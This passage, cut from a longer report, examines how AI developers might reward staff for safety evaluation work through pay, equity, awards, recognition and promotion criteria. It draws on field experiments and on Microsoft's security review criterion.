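If Amodei is right, length of service could be a rough guide to how people will react to a reward. Staff who joined when the shares might have become worthless took a bigger financial risk than those who joined shortly before the IPO. More of them may have come from conviction, so a bonus for safety work they already do would be more likely to crowd out that motivation. People who came mainly for the money have less of it to lose, but a modest bonus will do little to motivate them. The early hires are now also the richest, and years of rising wealth may have changed what they care about, so start date alone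 can't show how an employee will react.

High pay also complicates Bénabou and Tirole's prediction that a bonus damages people's reputation for caring. At a company where the average stake is worth tens of millions of dollars, colleagues may already doubt one another's motives. A bonus might then do less damage than it would to a charity volunteer's reputation. Or it might do more, if people still saw safety work as the one part of the job separate from money. The experiments can't settle this, because they compared paid work with unpaid work rather than two levels of high pay.

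Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned before the IPO and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Curi reports that several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

His resignation shows that high pay does not keep every critic at the company. It doesn't show how many critics stay for the money, because outsiders can't identify employees who object but keep quiet. Nor does it show how much conviction mattered compared with other things that make leaving easier, such as savings or another job offer. The colleagues provide different evidence because they spoke up while they still had jobs to lose, but several people in a company of 5,300 may be very unusual.

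Anthropic could learn much more from its own personnel records. If safety staff tend to resign just after a vesting date, equity is probably keeping some of them longer than they would otherwise stay. People who stay only for the equity may be poorly suited to work that depends on double-checking when nobody is watching. If someone would resign over safety, a $50,000 bonus is unlikely to make her test more carefully.

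### Skills that lose value quickly

Courses on safety methods go out of date quickly. When Delaney and colleagues finished their review in September 2024, they knew of only one paper that explicitly described its subject as controlling untrusted models. Even an excellent safety course two years earlier could not have taught this as an established method.

The policies that staff have to follow change quickly too. While Stelling and colleagues were working on their assessment, xAI and Google DeepMind replaced their safety frameworks, and Anthropic released a third version of its own. Microsoft committed to re-evaluating its models at least every six months, and the Korean company Naver every three months, so both evidently expect test results to go out of date quickly.

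Rapid change gives people less reason to learn a particular method. Suppose a method takes a researcher five days to learn, and she uses it once per release, saving the equivalent of two days of her time each time. Over four releases, she gains eight days for five days of effort. If a better method replaces it after two releases, she gains only four. These figures are invented, but an engineer with little interest in safety would reason the same way and wait to see which methods last.

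It also affects how long a developer can sensibly spread out a reward. If a skill loses half its usefulness every year, a quarter of that usefulness is left after two years and about 6 per cent after four. A developer that grants shares for mastering a particular test, vesting over four years, will still be paying for the skill when it is almost useless.

Some knowledge lasts longer than the methods that depend on it. With next year's models, it should still be useful to decide in advance what would count as a failure, notice when a test has become too easy and be suspicious of a clean result. It would make sense to reward people more for this kind of judgement, and for learning new methods quickly, than for holding a certificate. Grossman and Salas's advice to give people an early opportunity to use their training becomes more important, because a six-month wait could use up much of a method's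 useful life.

### The pressure to move fast

Many employers want their staff to hurry, but AI developers have described their race in unusually stark terms. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's main business plan is to build AI that helps build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. Amodei has written that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely (Fore).

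Competition can also weaken the standards an evaluation has to meet. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies judge their models' risk relative to that of competitors' models. Each company's standard can then fall when another's does, even if nobody has shown that the lower standard is safe. They also note that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what rivals do, although the company explained its reasons at length.

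A race changes the calculation for an individual researcher. In an earlier example, the promise of promotion barely outweighed a 0.6 chance that her evaluation would delay a release, an outcome she rated at −4. If a rival is about to launch a similar model, she might rate a delay at −5 instead. The promotion still adds 2.5 to the sum, but the possible delay now subtracts 3.0. Multiplying the total of −0.5 by her 0.8 chance of success gives a force of −0.4, so she would rather not run the evaluation.

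The findings about time and opportunity therefore become stronger at AI developers, and required reviews look better by comparison with rewards.

Competition for researchers might instead push companies towards safety. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says a rival that hears the same reason five times "gets really sick of it" and sets up a team to do the same. He presents this as a counterweight to a "race to the bottom", in which companies put commerce before safety (Fore). An OpenAI investor similarly told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety to keep their best researchers.

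Amodei has an obvious interest in telling this story, and he has offered no count of how often a rival changed its practice. It is plausible, though, that developers attract customers by moving quickly but attract researchers by being careful. If so, a believable scheme for rewarding safety expertise could help a developer recruit even if it had little effect on existing staff.

It is also unclear how much caution hurts a developer commercially. Amodei says Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mills points out that Anthropic lost government contracts because it refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models, but that its app then reached the top of the American download chart. A researcher who sees a careful decision followed by commercial success may worry less about causing a delay.

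### What published safety frameworks promise about staff culture

Written policies give some idea of whether companies have tried to make safety part of everyday work. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

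Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or lower on building a risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 per cent. Its framework includes making risk awareness part of engineers' and researchers' daily work, interviewing engineering teams about early signs of danger, and holding regular safety drills. xAI and Anthropic each scored 50 per cent, xAI because it might survey employees about important future developments in AI, and Anthropic because it has compulsory training in information security.

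These are quite different measures to score alike. Information security training may be valuable, but attending it is very different from testing a model for deception. NVIDIA's drills and interviews are closer to what the transfer research recommends, because they give people a reason to practise and a chance to tell someone what they have noticed. None of the measures that earned these scores offers promotion, pay or recognition for using a safety method well.

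Scores for what leaders say about risk were a little better. Anthropic, G42, xAI and Amazon each received 50 per cent, while Meta and Google DeepMind received 10 per cent. A leader's statement can make a later promise of reward more believable, but only if staff see the company act on it.

Stelling and colleagues stress that the scores cover published commitments, not practice. A company with a low score may reward safety work generously without saying so publicly, and one with a high score may do little of what it promised. The researchers add that companies further from the frontier may face less pressure to carry out their commitments, which makes ambitious ones easier to publish. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that AI developers neglect their staff's use of safety methods, and better evidence that outsiders can't rely on the companies' published policies to find out.

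### How the predictions change

| Difference at AI developers | Finding from other workplaces | Change in the prediction | Evidence for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high pay | Cash incentives raise performance | Weaker for modest bonuses | Good for Anthropic |
| Wealth in company shares | Consequences at work affect whether people use their training | Uncertain: shares can favour either a fast release or a careful one | Good on the shares, none on their effect |
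| Outside offers | Support from supervisors predicts transfer | Weaker for elite researchers, little changed for others | Press reports and a few prominent moves |
| Scarce computing power | People need an opportunity to use a new skill | Stronger, and computing time may work well as a reward | Good on scarcity, indirect on motivation |
| Credit for launches | Rewarding visible work draws effort away from the rest | Stronger | Mostly inference |
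| Limits on publishing | Praise tends to support motivation | Probably stronger for work that has to stay secret | A review of papers up to 2024 |
| Commercial value of some safety work | Rewards add little where people already do the work | Stronger for human feedback, weaker for work that may embarrass the company | The same review, now dated |
| Staff who joined for a mission | Some tangible rewards reduce interest in the work | Stronger for the committed, weaker for those who came for money | Anonymous accounts and one resignation |
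| Rapidly changing methods | Successful transfer lasts | Weaker as a goal for specific methods, stronger for judgement | Changing policies and new research areas |
| Racing between companies | Lack of time prevents people from using their training | Stronger | Company statements and published frameworks |

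## Designing recognition

A researcher with $10 million in shares may barely notice a modest bonus but still care a great deal about what other researchers think of her. An AI developer can appeal to that concern through recognition, which here means credit without a material payment. Different forms of recognition reach different audiences, which matters because much safety work is confidential.

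| Form | Who learns of it | Use for confidential work |
|---|---|---|
| Named authorship of a paper | Researchers everywhere, including future employers | None until the company publishes |
| Credit in a model's safety report | Anyone who reads the report | Some: the report can name her without describing her method |
| An internal talk | Colleagues with permission to hear it | Good |
| An award | Colleagues, and outsiders if the company announces it | Good, if the citation can stay vague |
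| Thanks from a respected colleague | The recipient and perhaps her team | Good |

AI developers can credit people by name for their work on safety reports. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 listed contributors by task, including a group that worked on the system card, the company's term for a safety report. But the list doesn't show that the prospect of credit led anyone to test more carefully.

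Researchers have studied awards more than other forms of recognition. In their review *Awards*, Gallus, Campbell and Gneezy (2025) trace an award's value to three sources: any material prize, what other people learn from it about the winner, and what the winner learns from it about herself. A purely symbolic award has only the last two. The experiments below took place in data entry, on Wikipedia, in laundries and in schools, so any application of their results to safety work is an inference.

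### What awards did in field experiments

Kosfeld and Neckermann (2011), in *Getting more work for nothing?*, hired students to work on a database for an international charity. They told some of the students that the best performer would receive a congratulatory card with no material value. These students outperformed the others by about 12 per cent on average, which Kosfeld and Neckermann attribute to a desire for status and social recognition.

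Bradler, Dur and colleagues (2014), in *Employee Recognition and Performance*, used a similar card but kept it a surprise. They paid students €25 in advance for three hours of data entry, in rooms of up to eight people. After two hours, a research assistant interrupted every group. In some rooms she also handed out thank-you cards signed by the president of the research institute, either to everyone or only to the best performers so far. The results for 340 students, compared with similar performers in rooms without cards, were:

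| Who received a card | Everyone's output | Recipients' output | Non-recipients' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +5.2% | +5.2% | – |
| The best three of eight | +7.3% | +3.3% | +10% |
| The best one of eight | +5.6% | About zero | +6.6% |

When three people received cards, the other five produced about five-sixths of the gain. Bradler and colleagues think these five had learned they were behind and wanted to conform to what the group seemed to regard as normal. Conformity can't explain why output also rose when everyone received a card, so they suggest that people were also returning a kindness. The cards mostly affected speed. Only 1.5 per cent of entries were wrong to begin with, which left little room to improve quality.

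Two follow-up studies support the finding about non-recipients. Hoogveld and Zubanov repeated the design in a university economics course, publicly recognising the best 30 per cent of students in some tutorial groups, and again the others improved most. In a laboratory experiment by Neckermann and Yang, people outside the top three improved by a similar amount when they only learned who the top three were. The ranking may therefore have caused much of the improvement, with the thanks adding little.

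Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, ran a longer test on German-language Wikipedia, where she created an award for new editors with the backing of experienced ones. Each month for eleven months, she screened out vandals and advertisers and chose 150 winners at random from the remaining newcomers. The winners received a digital edelweiss on their personal discussion page, and their pseudonyms appeared on a public list. Among the 4,007 editors she studied, 42 per cent of the winners were active in the following month, compared with 35 per cent of the others. In the fourth quarter after the award, the figures were 26 and 23 per cent.

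Gallus suggests that winners came to see themselves as members of the community. They were more willing to do its routine work, for example, with 19 per cent joining discussions with other editors in the first month, compared with 13 per cent of non-winners. Status, appreciation and the knowledge that somebody had evaluated their work may also have contributed, and her experiment can't separate these explanations. She also calculates that if one in ten hypotheses of this kind is true, her statistically significant main result makes this one about 69 per cent likely to be true.

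An attendance award had much worse effects. In *Motivational spillovers from awards* (2016), Gubler, Larkin and Pierce studied a company that introduced the award at one of its five industrial laundries. Employees who had often been late became more punctual, but the improvement did not become a habit, and people gamed the eligibility rules. Employees whose attendance had always been excellent lost motivation. In a 2013 working paper, *The Dirty Laundry of Employee Award Programs*, the same researchers estimated that productivity fell by 6 to 8 per cent among people who had already been punctual or highly productive, and by 1.4 per cent across the plant. Their explanation is that it seemed unfair for the company to start honouring people for something that others had always done without thanks. The scheme included a prize draw for gift cards, so it wasn't pure recognition, and the company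 did not choose the plant at random.

A newer and much larger experiment also counts against attendance awards. Robinson, Gallus and colleagues (2019), in *The demotivating effect (and unintended message) of awards*, randomly assigned 15,329 American school students to a promised award for perfect attendance, a surprise award for past attendance, or no award. The promise made no difference on average, and attendance fell once the offer had ended. Students who received a surprise award later missed more school than those without one, a result that only 2 per cent of the teachers surveyed had predicted. Follow-up surveys suggest that recipients thought they had already done more than the school expected and could take a day off.

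An award for one part of a job doesn't always harm the other parts. *Awards at work* (Cueni, Frey and Neckermann, 2010) compared award winners at a bank's call centre with similar colleagues and found that the winners worked harder afterwards, probably because they cared about their image. In a later version of the study, Neckermann, Cueni and Frey (2012) report that winners also improved in a part of the job that the award did not cover.

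These results may differ because of what each award honoured. Employers and schools expect everyone to attend, so an award for attendance can suggest that it is optional, much as the bonus did for the retail apprentices. Writing for an encyclopedia and handling calls unusually well go beyond the minimum. This distinction doesn't always hold, because Markham, Scott and McKee (2002) reported that personal recognition reduced absence at a manufacturing plant. Still, an AI developer would be wise not to give awards for running the deception test that every release requires, but it could honour someone who shows that the test misses a kind of lie.

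The laundry study also suggests giving the first awards to experienced specialists, which would add no expense. If an AI developer creates a safety award to attract newcomers, and the first three winners are engineers who have each run one evaluation, specialists who have run dozens may feel as the punctual laundry workers did.

### Who gives it, and to how many

None of these experiments isolated the effect of who gives the recognition. Bradler and colleagues used the signature of a well-known economist, and Gallus recruited respected editors, so both assumed that the giver's standing matters. In safety work the giver also has to understand what the person did. An evaluation specialist can write the specific kind of praise that raised interest in the crowding-out experiments, whereas a chief executive reading out a list of names mainly provides an audience. A developer can have an expert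 choose the winner and write the citation, and have an executive present it.

An engineer on a product team might value thanks from the head of that product more than thanks from the safety team. She already knows that safety specialists approve of testing, but not whether the product head will hold it against her that she delayed the launch.

Recognising three people in eight produced the largest average gain in the data-entry experiment, but chance could explain the differences between the three versions. The mechanism may also not carry over to safety work. A slow typist who learns that she is behind can type faster, but an engineer who is held up by a lack of computing time can't catch up that way. Another engineer might catch up by running more evaluations and reading each one less carefully. Bradler and colleagues advise against relying on scarce recognition where results depend mainly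 on the best performers, who hardly responded to it. The search for new kinds of dangerous behaviour may well be work of this kind.

If everyone wins an award, winning it gives no information about a person's work. Gallus warns that awards must stay rare to keep their value. Personal thanks probably lose value more slowly as they become more common, provided each message describes a different piece of work. So it seems reasonable to give few awards and to give detailed thanks often.

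### Whether to announce it

The evidence on promised awards conflicts. Kosfeld and Neckermann announced their card in advance and saw output rise by 12 per cent. But Bradler and colleagues mention another data-entry experiment of their own, in which they promised cards to the three best performers and found no sign of an effect. Because the tasks and workers were so similar but the results differed, the 12 per cent figure is a poor basis for a forecast.

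Announcing an award in advance tells staff what the company values, which matters if engineers doubt that anyone cares about evaluations. It also gives them criteria to game, as some laundry workers did. A surprise award avoids this, but it can't influence anyone beforehand, and staff soon come to expect one given every December.

The Wikipedia award had a public page that explained its purpose and listed past winners, but set no performance standard to aim for. A developer could likewise say that it honours people who find weaknesses in its safety tests, without promising a prize for finding a certain number. It should publish its reasons internally after each award, because secret criteria can look like favouritism. Over a few years, staff would learn more about what good safety work looks like from these explanations than they could from a scoring formula.

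### People and teams, learning and use

A deception evaluation often needs someone to design the scenarios, someone to run them and a release manager willing to wait for the result. An award to the designer alone would overlook the others and might make them less willing to help next time, while an award to "the evaluations team" would hide who did what. Gallus cites research in which people contributed more when they knew others could identify their share of a joint effort. This is a reason to credit the team for the result and list each person's part in it, as many scientific journals do. If AI agents ran the tests, the list should name whoever specified the tests and checked the output.

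Little direct evidence supports team recognition. Condly and colleagues found large gains from team incentives, but those incentives were cash and other tangible rewards.

A person's first real evaluation is a better occasion for an award than completing a course. A course badge certifies that someone has met a basic standard, which is useful to a manager who needs to know who can run a test, but test scores predict later use too poorly for a badge to be a good basis for an award. Neckermann and colleagues found that a first award improved other parts of the job much more than later ones did, and newcomers in Gallus's study responded to recognition for quite small contributions. Thanks from an expert within a week of an engineer's first evaluation may therefore achieve more than a prize for her tenth.

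Restivo and van de Rijt (2014), however, studied informal awards on Wikipedia and warned that rewards could discourage editors who were not yet well established. Gallus found the opposite with a formal award from a respected group. For newcomers, the source of recognition may therefore matter more than its timing.

### Credit for work that has to stay secret

In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised an encryption method. Four years later, three academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently invented the same method, which is called RSA after their initials. GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997, a few weeks after the death of his colleague James Ellis, who had first shown that such a method was possible.

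Safety researchers at AI developers are unlikely to wait 24 years for public credit, but even a short delay can hurt someone who changes jobs in the meantime. Secrecy can also limit credit inside the company, since an internal talk brings little status if only six people are allowed to attend.

Confidentiality may nevertheless make an award more valuable. Gallus and colleagues argue that people learn more from an award when they can't observe the work or lack the expertise to judge it. One of their examples is the Légion d'honneur, which Napoleon created when armies had grown so large that few people could see any one soldier's bravery. By the same reasoning, people could learn more about a researcher from an award for a secret defence than from one for a published paper.

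A prize can show outsiders that a researcher's work is good only if they trust the giver. An AI developer has an interest in presenting its safety work as excellent, so rivals may discount its prizes. A small outside panel, bound to secrecy, would be more credible, although the company would have to show it the work. A simpler step is for the company and the researcher to agree in writing what she may say about her work, for instance that she "designed a test that led the company to change its safeguards before a release". The company might resist because such a statement helps rivals recruit her, but without it she has a reason to prefer work she can publish.

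The Wikipedia experiment suggests that purely internal credit may motivate people. The award kept more editors active, even though they worked under pseudonyms and it could hardly help their careers. Only about 6 per cent of winners displayed it on their profile page. But the editors were volunteers with no promotion or job offer at stake, and ambitious researchers may be less easily satisfied.

### Recognition or a small bonus

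Frey and Neckermann (2008), in *Academics Appreciate Awards*, argue that awards suit scientific work better than performance pay because the tasks are hard to define in advance and because an award signals talent to outsiders. Both points apply to safety research, though confidentiality weakens the signal to outsiders. A judge can honour an ingenious test after seeing it, whereas a bonus scheme usually has to specify beforehand what it will pay for. Recognition also avoids the suspicion that someone ran a test for the money.

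Safety specialists may respond to recognition less than one would expect. Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2017) varied how meaningful a job seemed to workers and offered some of them money or recognition. Money raised performance however meaningful the job seemed, but recognition raised it less among workers who saw the job as meaningful. The researchers suggest that meaning and recognition may motivate people in the same way, so that one partly replaces the other. If so, recognition should have more effect on an engineer who regards evaluations as a chore than on a specialist who thinks they prevent disasters.

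Money may also motivate people whom a card does not. In the data-entry setting, the three best performers improved significantly when they received money along with the card, although the card alone made no clear difference to them. They were students paid €25 for an afternoon, so this result is weak evidence of how millionaires would react.

Major honours can draw people away from the work that earned them. Borjas and Doran (2015) found that Fields Medal winners went on to publish less than comparable mathematicians who had not won, partly because they turned to unfamiliar subjects. An internal safety award carries far less prestige, but a winner might also use her new standing to move to a more fashionable project.

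The more immediate danger is that praise without promotion looks insincere. To use invented numbers, suppose engineers see a 0.3 chance that safety work will count towards promotion, which they value at 5. The company creates an award that they value at 2 and think they have a 0.2 chance of winning, which adds 0.4 to their motivation in Vroom's formula. The promotion committee then passes over two of the winners in favour of people who launched products, and the engineers lower their estimate from 0.3 to 0.1. That subtracts 1.0, leaving them less motivated than before the award. Because the award is public, everyone can more easily notice whether its winners are promoted.

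The data-entry experiments could not detect this effect. Bradler and colleagues told their students that the job was a single session and the institute was not looking for permanent assistants, so none of them could hope for promotion as staff at an AI developer can. For wealthy specialists, detailed credit from an expert is probably still a better reward than a few thousand dollars, mainly because the money would make so little difference to them. But a company that is unwilling to count safety work towards promotion would do better to thank people privately and specifically than to hold a ceremony.

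## Setting promotion criteria

A promotion changes someone's job for years, so it can easily matter more than a bonus to an ambitious researcher. In an invented example, a promotion would raise her pay by $150,000 a year and she expects to stay for another four years, so it is worth $600,000 to her. Anything that improves her chance of promotion by 10 percentage points is then worth $60,000, more than a $50,000 bonus. Neither sum would mean much to someone with $10 million in shares, but promotion also brings authority over projects, schedules and computing time, which even a wealthy researcher can't buy.

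Colleagues rarely know who received a bonus, but they all see who was promoted to lead the team, and they infer what the company values. The new leader will also decide whether the next researcher gets two free days before a release. A promotion committee's choice therefore influences both the people who hope for promotion and those who will work for the new leader.

### Promotion as a tournament

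Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, compared promotion to a sporting contest. In their model, two workers compete for one prize. Each worker's output depends on effort and luck, and whoever produces more wins, by however small a margin. Each worker keeps adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it is likely to bring in:

cost of a little more effort = (winner's reward − loser's reward) × increase in the chance of winning

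If luck or misjudgement largely decides who is promoted, extra effort barely changes anyone's chances. Suppose two equally good engineers compete for a post worth $600,000 more than their present jobs, and one of them can spend a week on a deception evaluation. If the committee recognises the quality of that work, her score rises by a tenth of the typical random error in the committee's score for each candidate. Her chance of promotion then rises from 50 to about 52.8 per cent, which is worth about $17,000. Doubling the random error halves the gain to about $8,500. If the committee ignores safety work and the week away from launches lowers her score by the same tenth, she loses about $17,000 in expected value.

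Lazear and Rosen showed that when luck has more influence on who gets promoted, an employer can maintain effort by offering a bigger prize. An AI developer can also reduce the influence of luck by having experts read the work, which seems a better use of money when the staff are already rich. Having staff compete for promotion suits work that is hard to measure, because a committee can decide who did better without measuring each person's safety expertise.

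The main drawback of strong promotion incentives is that they make colleagues rivals. *Incentives for Helping on the Job* (Drago and Garvey, 1998) found that Australian employees with such incentives worked harder but helped one another less. A deception evaluation often depends on help from people who would gain nothing from its success, so a promotion committee should credit candidates for helping with other people's evaluations.

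There is reasonable evidence that promotion incentives affect effort, though none of it comes from AI developers. In *Promotion Incentives in the Public Sector*, Karachiwalla and Park (2017) found that Chinese schoolteachers worked harder in the years before they became eligible for promotion, and less hard after being repeatedly passed over. In a field experiment with health workers in Sierra Leone, Deserranno, Kastrau and León-Ciliotta (2021) found that linking promotion to performance raised productivity, especially when workers expected a large pay rise. Where promotion did not depend on merit, workers became less productive when they learned that senior posts paid much more. An AI developer that advertises generous senior pay but ignores safety work in promotion decisions might discourage its evaluators in the same way.

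### Promoting the best salespeople

Using promotion as a reward can produce worse managers. The Peter principle holds that organisations promote people for doing well in their current job until they reach one they do badly. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) studied sales workers at 131 firms. The best sellers were the most likely to become managers, but new managers who had sold twice as much as others before promotion had subordinates who performed about 7.5 per cent worse. Sellers who had often shared sales with colleagues made better managers, but the firms gave that experience too little weight when deciding whom to promote.

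Mediocre sellers needed other strengths to win promotion and star sellers didn't, so the result doesn't mean that selling well makes someone a bad manager. The firms gave sales too much weight if they only wanted good managers, but they may also have wanted the hope of promotion to motivate everyone still selling. Firms relied less on sales figures when managers had more responsibility and when strong commissions already motivated the sellers.

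An AI developer that promotes researchers on capability results alone could make a similar mistake. Its leaders would know how to improve a model's scores, but only some would also protect time for evaluations. The parallel is an inference and may exaggerate the problem. Someone who understands a training run very well may be the first to notice that something has gone wrong, whereas a talent for selling is less useful to a sales manager. Still, a committee choosing who will control a release schedule should look for evidence of how the candidate uses that kind of power, for example by asking what she did the last time someone else's test threatened her launch.

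The finding about commissions suggests that a developer could separate the two purposes by rewarding launches mainly with money and choosing leaders mainly for how they are likely to lead.

### Security in performance reviews at Microsoft

Microsoft set the closest large precedent for a company-wide safety criterion in 2024, when it added security to every employee's performance review. Cybersecurity differs from AI safety, but both require engineers to spend time preventing harm that may never happen, often while a release is waiting.

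Microsoft tied rewards to security after serious failures. In 2023, a Chinese hacking group broke into the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including senior American officials, and Russian state hackers later gained access to the email of Microsoft executives. A US government review board called the company's security culture "inadequate", as GeekWire reported. In May 2024, Microsoft announced in *Security above all else* that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security plans and milestones. In a memo, *Prioritizing security above all else* (2024), chief executive Satya Nadella added that the new security standards would play a part in decisions about hiring and rewards.

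Kathleen Hogan, the head of human resources, extended the change to all other employees on 5 August 2024 by introducing the "Security Core Priority", which she wrote was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise". Employees had to set a security priority, with some elements common to everyone and an optional part for their own role, and discuss their progress with their manager in reviews held two or three times a year.

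Microsoft was vaguer about the reward. Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security* quotes an internal document that made security work "a key input" when managers recommended rewards. Verdict's *Microsoft links security accountability to employee promotion according to internal memo* reported that employees who were not proactive about security could miss promotions and pay rises. But according to GeekWire, the company did not say how much the change could affect anyone's pay. In Vroom's terms, employees had some reason to believe that security work would be rewarded, but little idea how large the reward would be or how likely they were to get it.

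The criterion was only one part of a large programme. By Microsoft's account, employees had to take three security courses a year, 90 minutes in total, with new content each time. The company also opened a security academy with courses for particular roles, and from autumn 2025 it aimed to recruit at least 5 per cent of employees as volunteer "security ambassadors". Microsoft reported further results in its April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, and in a November 2025 edition.

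| What Microsoft measured | Result | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of required security courses | 99% | Almost everyone attended |
| Satisfaction with the courses | Up from 144 in fiscal 2023 to 170 in 2025 | People liked the courses more |
| Relevance of the courses, as rated by staff | Up from 144 to 169 over the same period | People found them more useful |
| Participation in the security academy | 50,000 employees | Many people took further training |
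| Employees with a security priority | All of them by December 2024 | Managers carried out the new procedure |
| Engineers' attitudes to security | Up nine points since early 2024 | Opinions improved, for whatever reason |
| Passwords and keys exposed in code | Found and fixed in 99.5% of cases | Security was good in this respect, but the cause is unclear |

None of these results shows that the review criterion changed how securely anyone worked. The satisfaction scores start from a year before the criterion existed, and how much people like a course predicts very poorly whether they use what it taught. Microsoft gave almost all employees the criterion at about the same time, alongside new training and technical controls, so it had no similar group without the criterion for comparison. Practical 365's *Practical Protection* says it is difficult to tell from outside whether the wider programme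 is working.

Microsoft says that tying leaders' pay to security has led to measurable improvements, especially in keeping passwords and keys out of code. This is plausible because executives can order changes and fund them, but the company has not published a comparison that separates the effect of pay from other causes.

Some of the clearest progress came from controls that leave employees little choice. In April 2025, a phishing-resistant login method protected 92 per cent of employees' everyday accounts. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the method protected 99.97 per cent of user and device combinations, which is a slightly different measure. A company can enforce a login method centrally without persuading anyone to care about it, so in that respect it is more like a required review than a promotion criterion.

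There is also a hint, from one employee's account of one launch, that Microsoft did not always put security ahead of deadlines. In 2025, when security had been part of everyone's review for about a year, the company added a coding model from xAI to GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant. *Microsoft is quietly walking back its diversity efforts*, Digitpatrox's repost of an article from The Verge, quotes the anonymous employee as saying that Microsoft did so with "a rushed security review" and "a coerced and unwilling engineering team".

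### Whether the criterion still applies

Microsoft weakened the criterion in November 2025. The review form no longer includes a question about what employees did to make the company more secure. Digitpatrox reports that the company instead told staff that core priorities were now "simply called goals, with at least one goal focused on security". People Matters' *Microsoft updates policy, removes DEI from required employee assessment areas*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, describes security as the only required priority left.

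The requirement probably still applies in 2026, although the reports that explicitly confirm it describe the change made in late 2025. Nadella (2026) still named security as a company priority in *Updates in two of our core priorities*. In July, Microsoft called security a core responsibility of every employee, and its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) mentions "strengthening performance expectations" as part of its security culture.

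Other changes may have changed how much the goal is worth. Chowdhury (2026), in *‘Retired’: Microsoft phases out Perspectives peer feedback tool*, reports that Microsoft has introduced a five-level rating, told managers to reduce the number of senior engineering posts, and retired the tool colleagues used to give each other written feedback. Fewer senior posts mean fewer chances of promotion for anyone. Without written feedback, a manager may find it harder to learn that an engineer spent two days helping another team fix a security flaw.

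Microsoft's earlier requirement to set diversity goals did not last. From around 2018, employees had to set one for their reviews, and Umoh (2023), in *Microsoft instructed all workers to set diversity goals in performance reviews*, reports a 270 per cent increase in employees taking optional courses on the subject. This suggests a review criterion can get people to attend courses, though it doesn't show that they behaved differently afterwards. One employee told The Verge that the requirement had seemed "completely insincere and performative". Microsoft dropped it in the same month it weakened the security question. Staff who have seen one mandatory priority dropped may reasonably wonder how long the next will last.

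An AI developer could improve on Microsoft's version by naming a specific behaviour for each job, telling people how it affects promotion, and promising to keep the criterion for a fixed period. A researcher won't build a two-year record of careful evaluations if she expects the company to drop the criterion before then.

### What responsible-AI staff said about their careers

Before safety teams at AI developers became large, Rakova, Yang, Cramer and Chowdhury (2021) interviewed 26 people in technology companies for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. The interviewees worked on "responsible AI", which covers problems such as unfair or opaque decisions by software. Many did this work on top of their official jobs and got little credit for it, because their companies used measures of success built around products. They wanted companies to make the work part of people's formal roles and evaluations.

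Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila (2023) interviewed 25 practitioners for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. The practitioners' companies put product launches first, and ethical work was hard to express in the numbers managers wanted. Practitioners who raised problems took personal risks, especially if they came from marginalised groups. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships practitioners relied on. A reorganisation could also damage a promotion case, because the manager who understood an employee's best work might no longer be the one describing it to the committee.

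*Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (Madaio, Kapania and colleagues, 2024) describes practitioners who learned much of what they knew from colleagues or through their own searches. If safety methods spread in the same way, the people who answer their colleagues' questions are doing valuable work that doesn't appear in launch records.

These studies describe problems that interviewees had noticed. They can't show how common the problems are, or that a different review would have solved them. Most of the research concerned fairness in ordinary products, and today's AI developers have safety teams with their own managers. The findings probably apply better to an engineer who does safety work in addition to her main job than to an evaluation specialist whose manager does the same kind of work.

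### Three ways to count safety work

A developer could require a minimum standard of safety work for every promotion. For a reinforcement learning engineer, the standard might be a year of checking new tasks for ways to cheat before they enter training. Successful launches would not make up for failing to meet it. The rule is easy to explain, and it reaches the engineers who have the most room to improve. But it gives people who have already met the standard no reason to do more, and managers may be reluctant to block a good colleague's promotion over it.

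That reluctance can weaken the standard considerably. *Where All the Children Are Above Average*, a meta-analysis by Jawahar and Williams (1997), found that ratings used for decisions such as pay and promotion were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings collected for research or feedback. If honest ratings would put 16 in every 100 engineers below the standard, ratings inflated by that much would put only about nine below it.

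A second option is to score safety work and add it to the rest of a candidate's record with a fixed weight. This rewards people for going beyond the minimum, but the official weight can be misleading. Suppose safety counts for 20 per cent and launches for 80 per cent, both scored out of five. Launch scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 1.0, but cautious managers give nearly everyone a three or a four for safety, so that standard deviation is only 0.3. An engineer who is one standard deviation better at launches gains 0.8 points, while one who is one standard deviation better at safety gains 0.06. Launches therefore matter about thirteen times as much as safety, although their official weight is only four times as large. A committee can correct this by putting both sets of scores on the same scale, but doing so also magnifies any errors in the safety scores. A bigger weight on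 the easily counted part also worsens the multitask problem.

A developer can instead create a separate ladder on which safety specialists rise to the same pay and seniority as research managers without managing people or launching products. Many engineering companies have had such technical ladders for decades. For *The Dual Ladder* (1986), Allen and Katz surveyed nearly 1,500 engineers and scientists at nine American organisations. More of them preferred interesting projects, with or without promotion, than preferred either the managerial or the technical ladder. A senior title may therefore matter little to a specialist unless it also lets her choose which dangerous behaviour to investigate.

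People on the safety ladder also need authority. If a "principal safety researcher" has the salary of a research director but can't get computing time or delay a release, her colleagues will soon learn that the director's title counts for more. A separate ladder also doesn't reward safety work by engineers outside it, who may decide that safety is now other people's job.

| Design | Whom it motivates most | What the panel has to judge | Likely failure |
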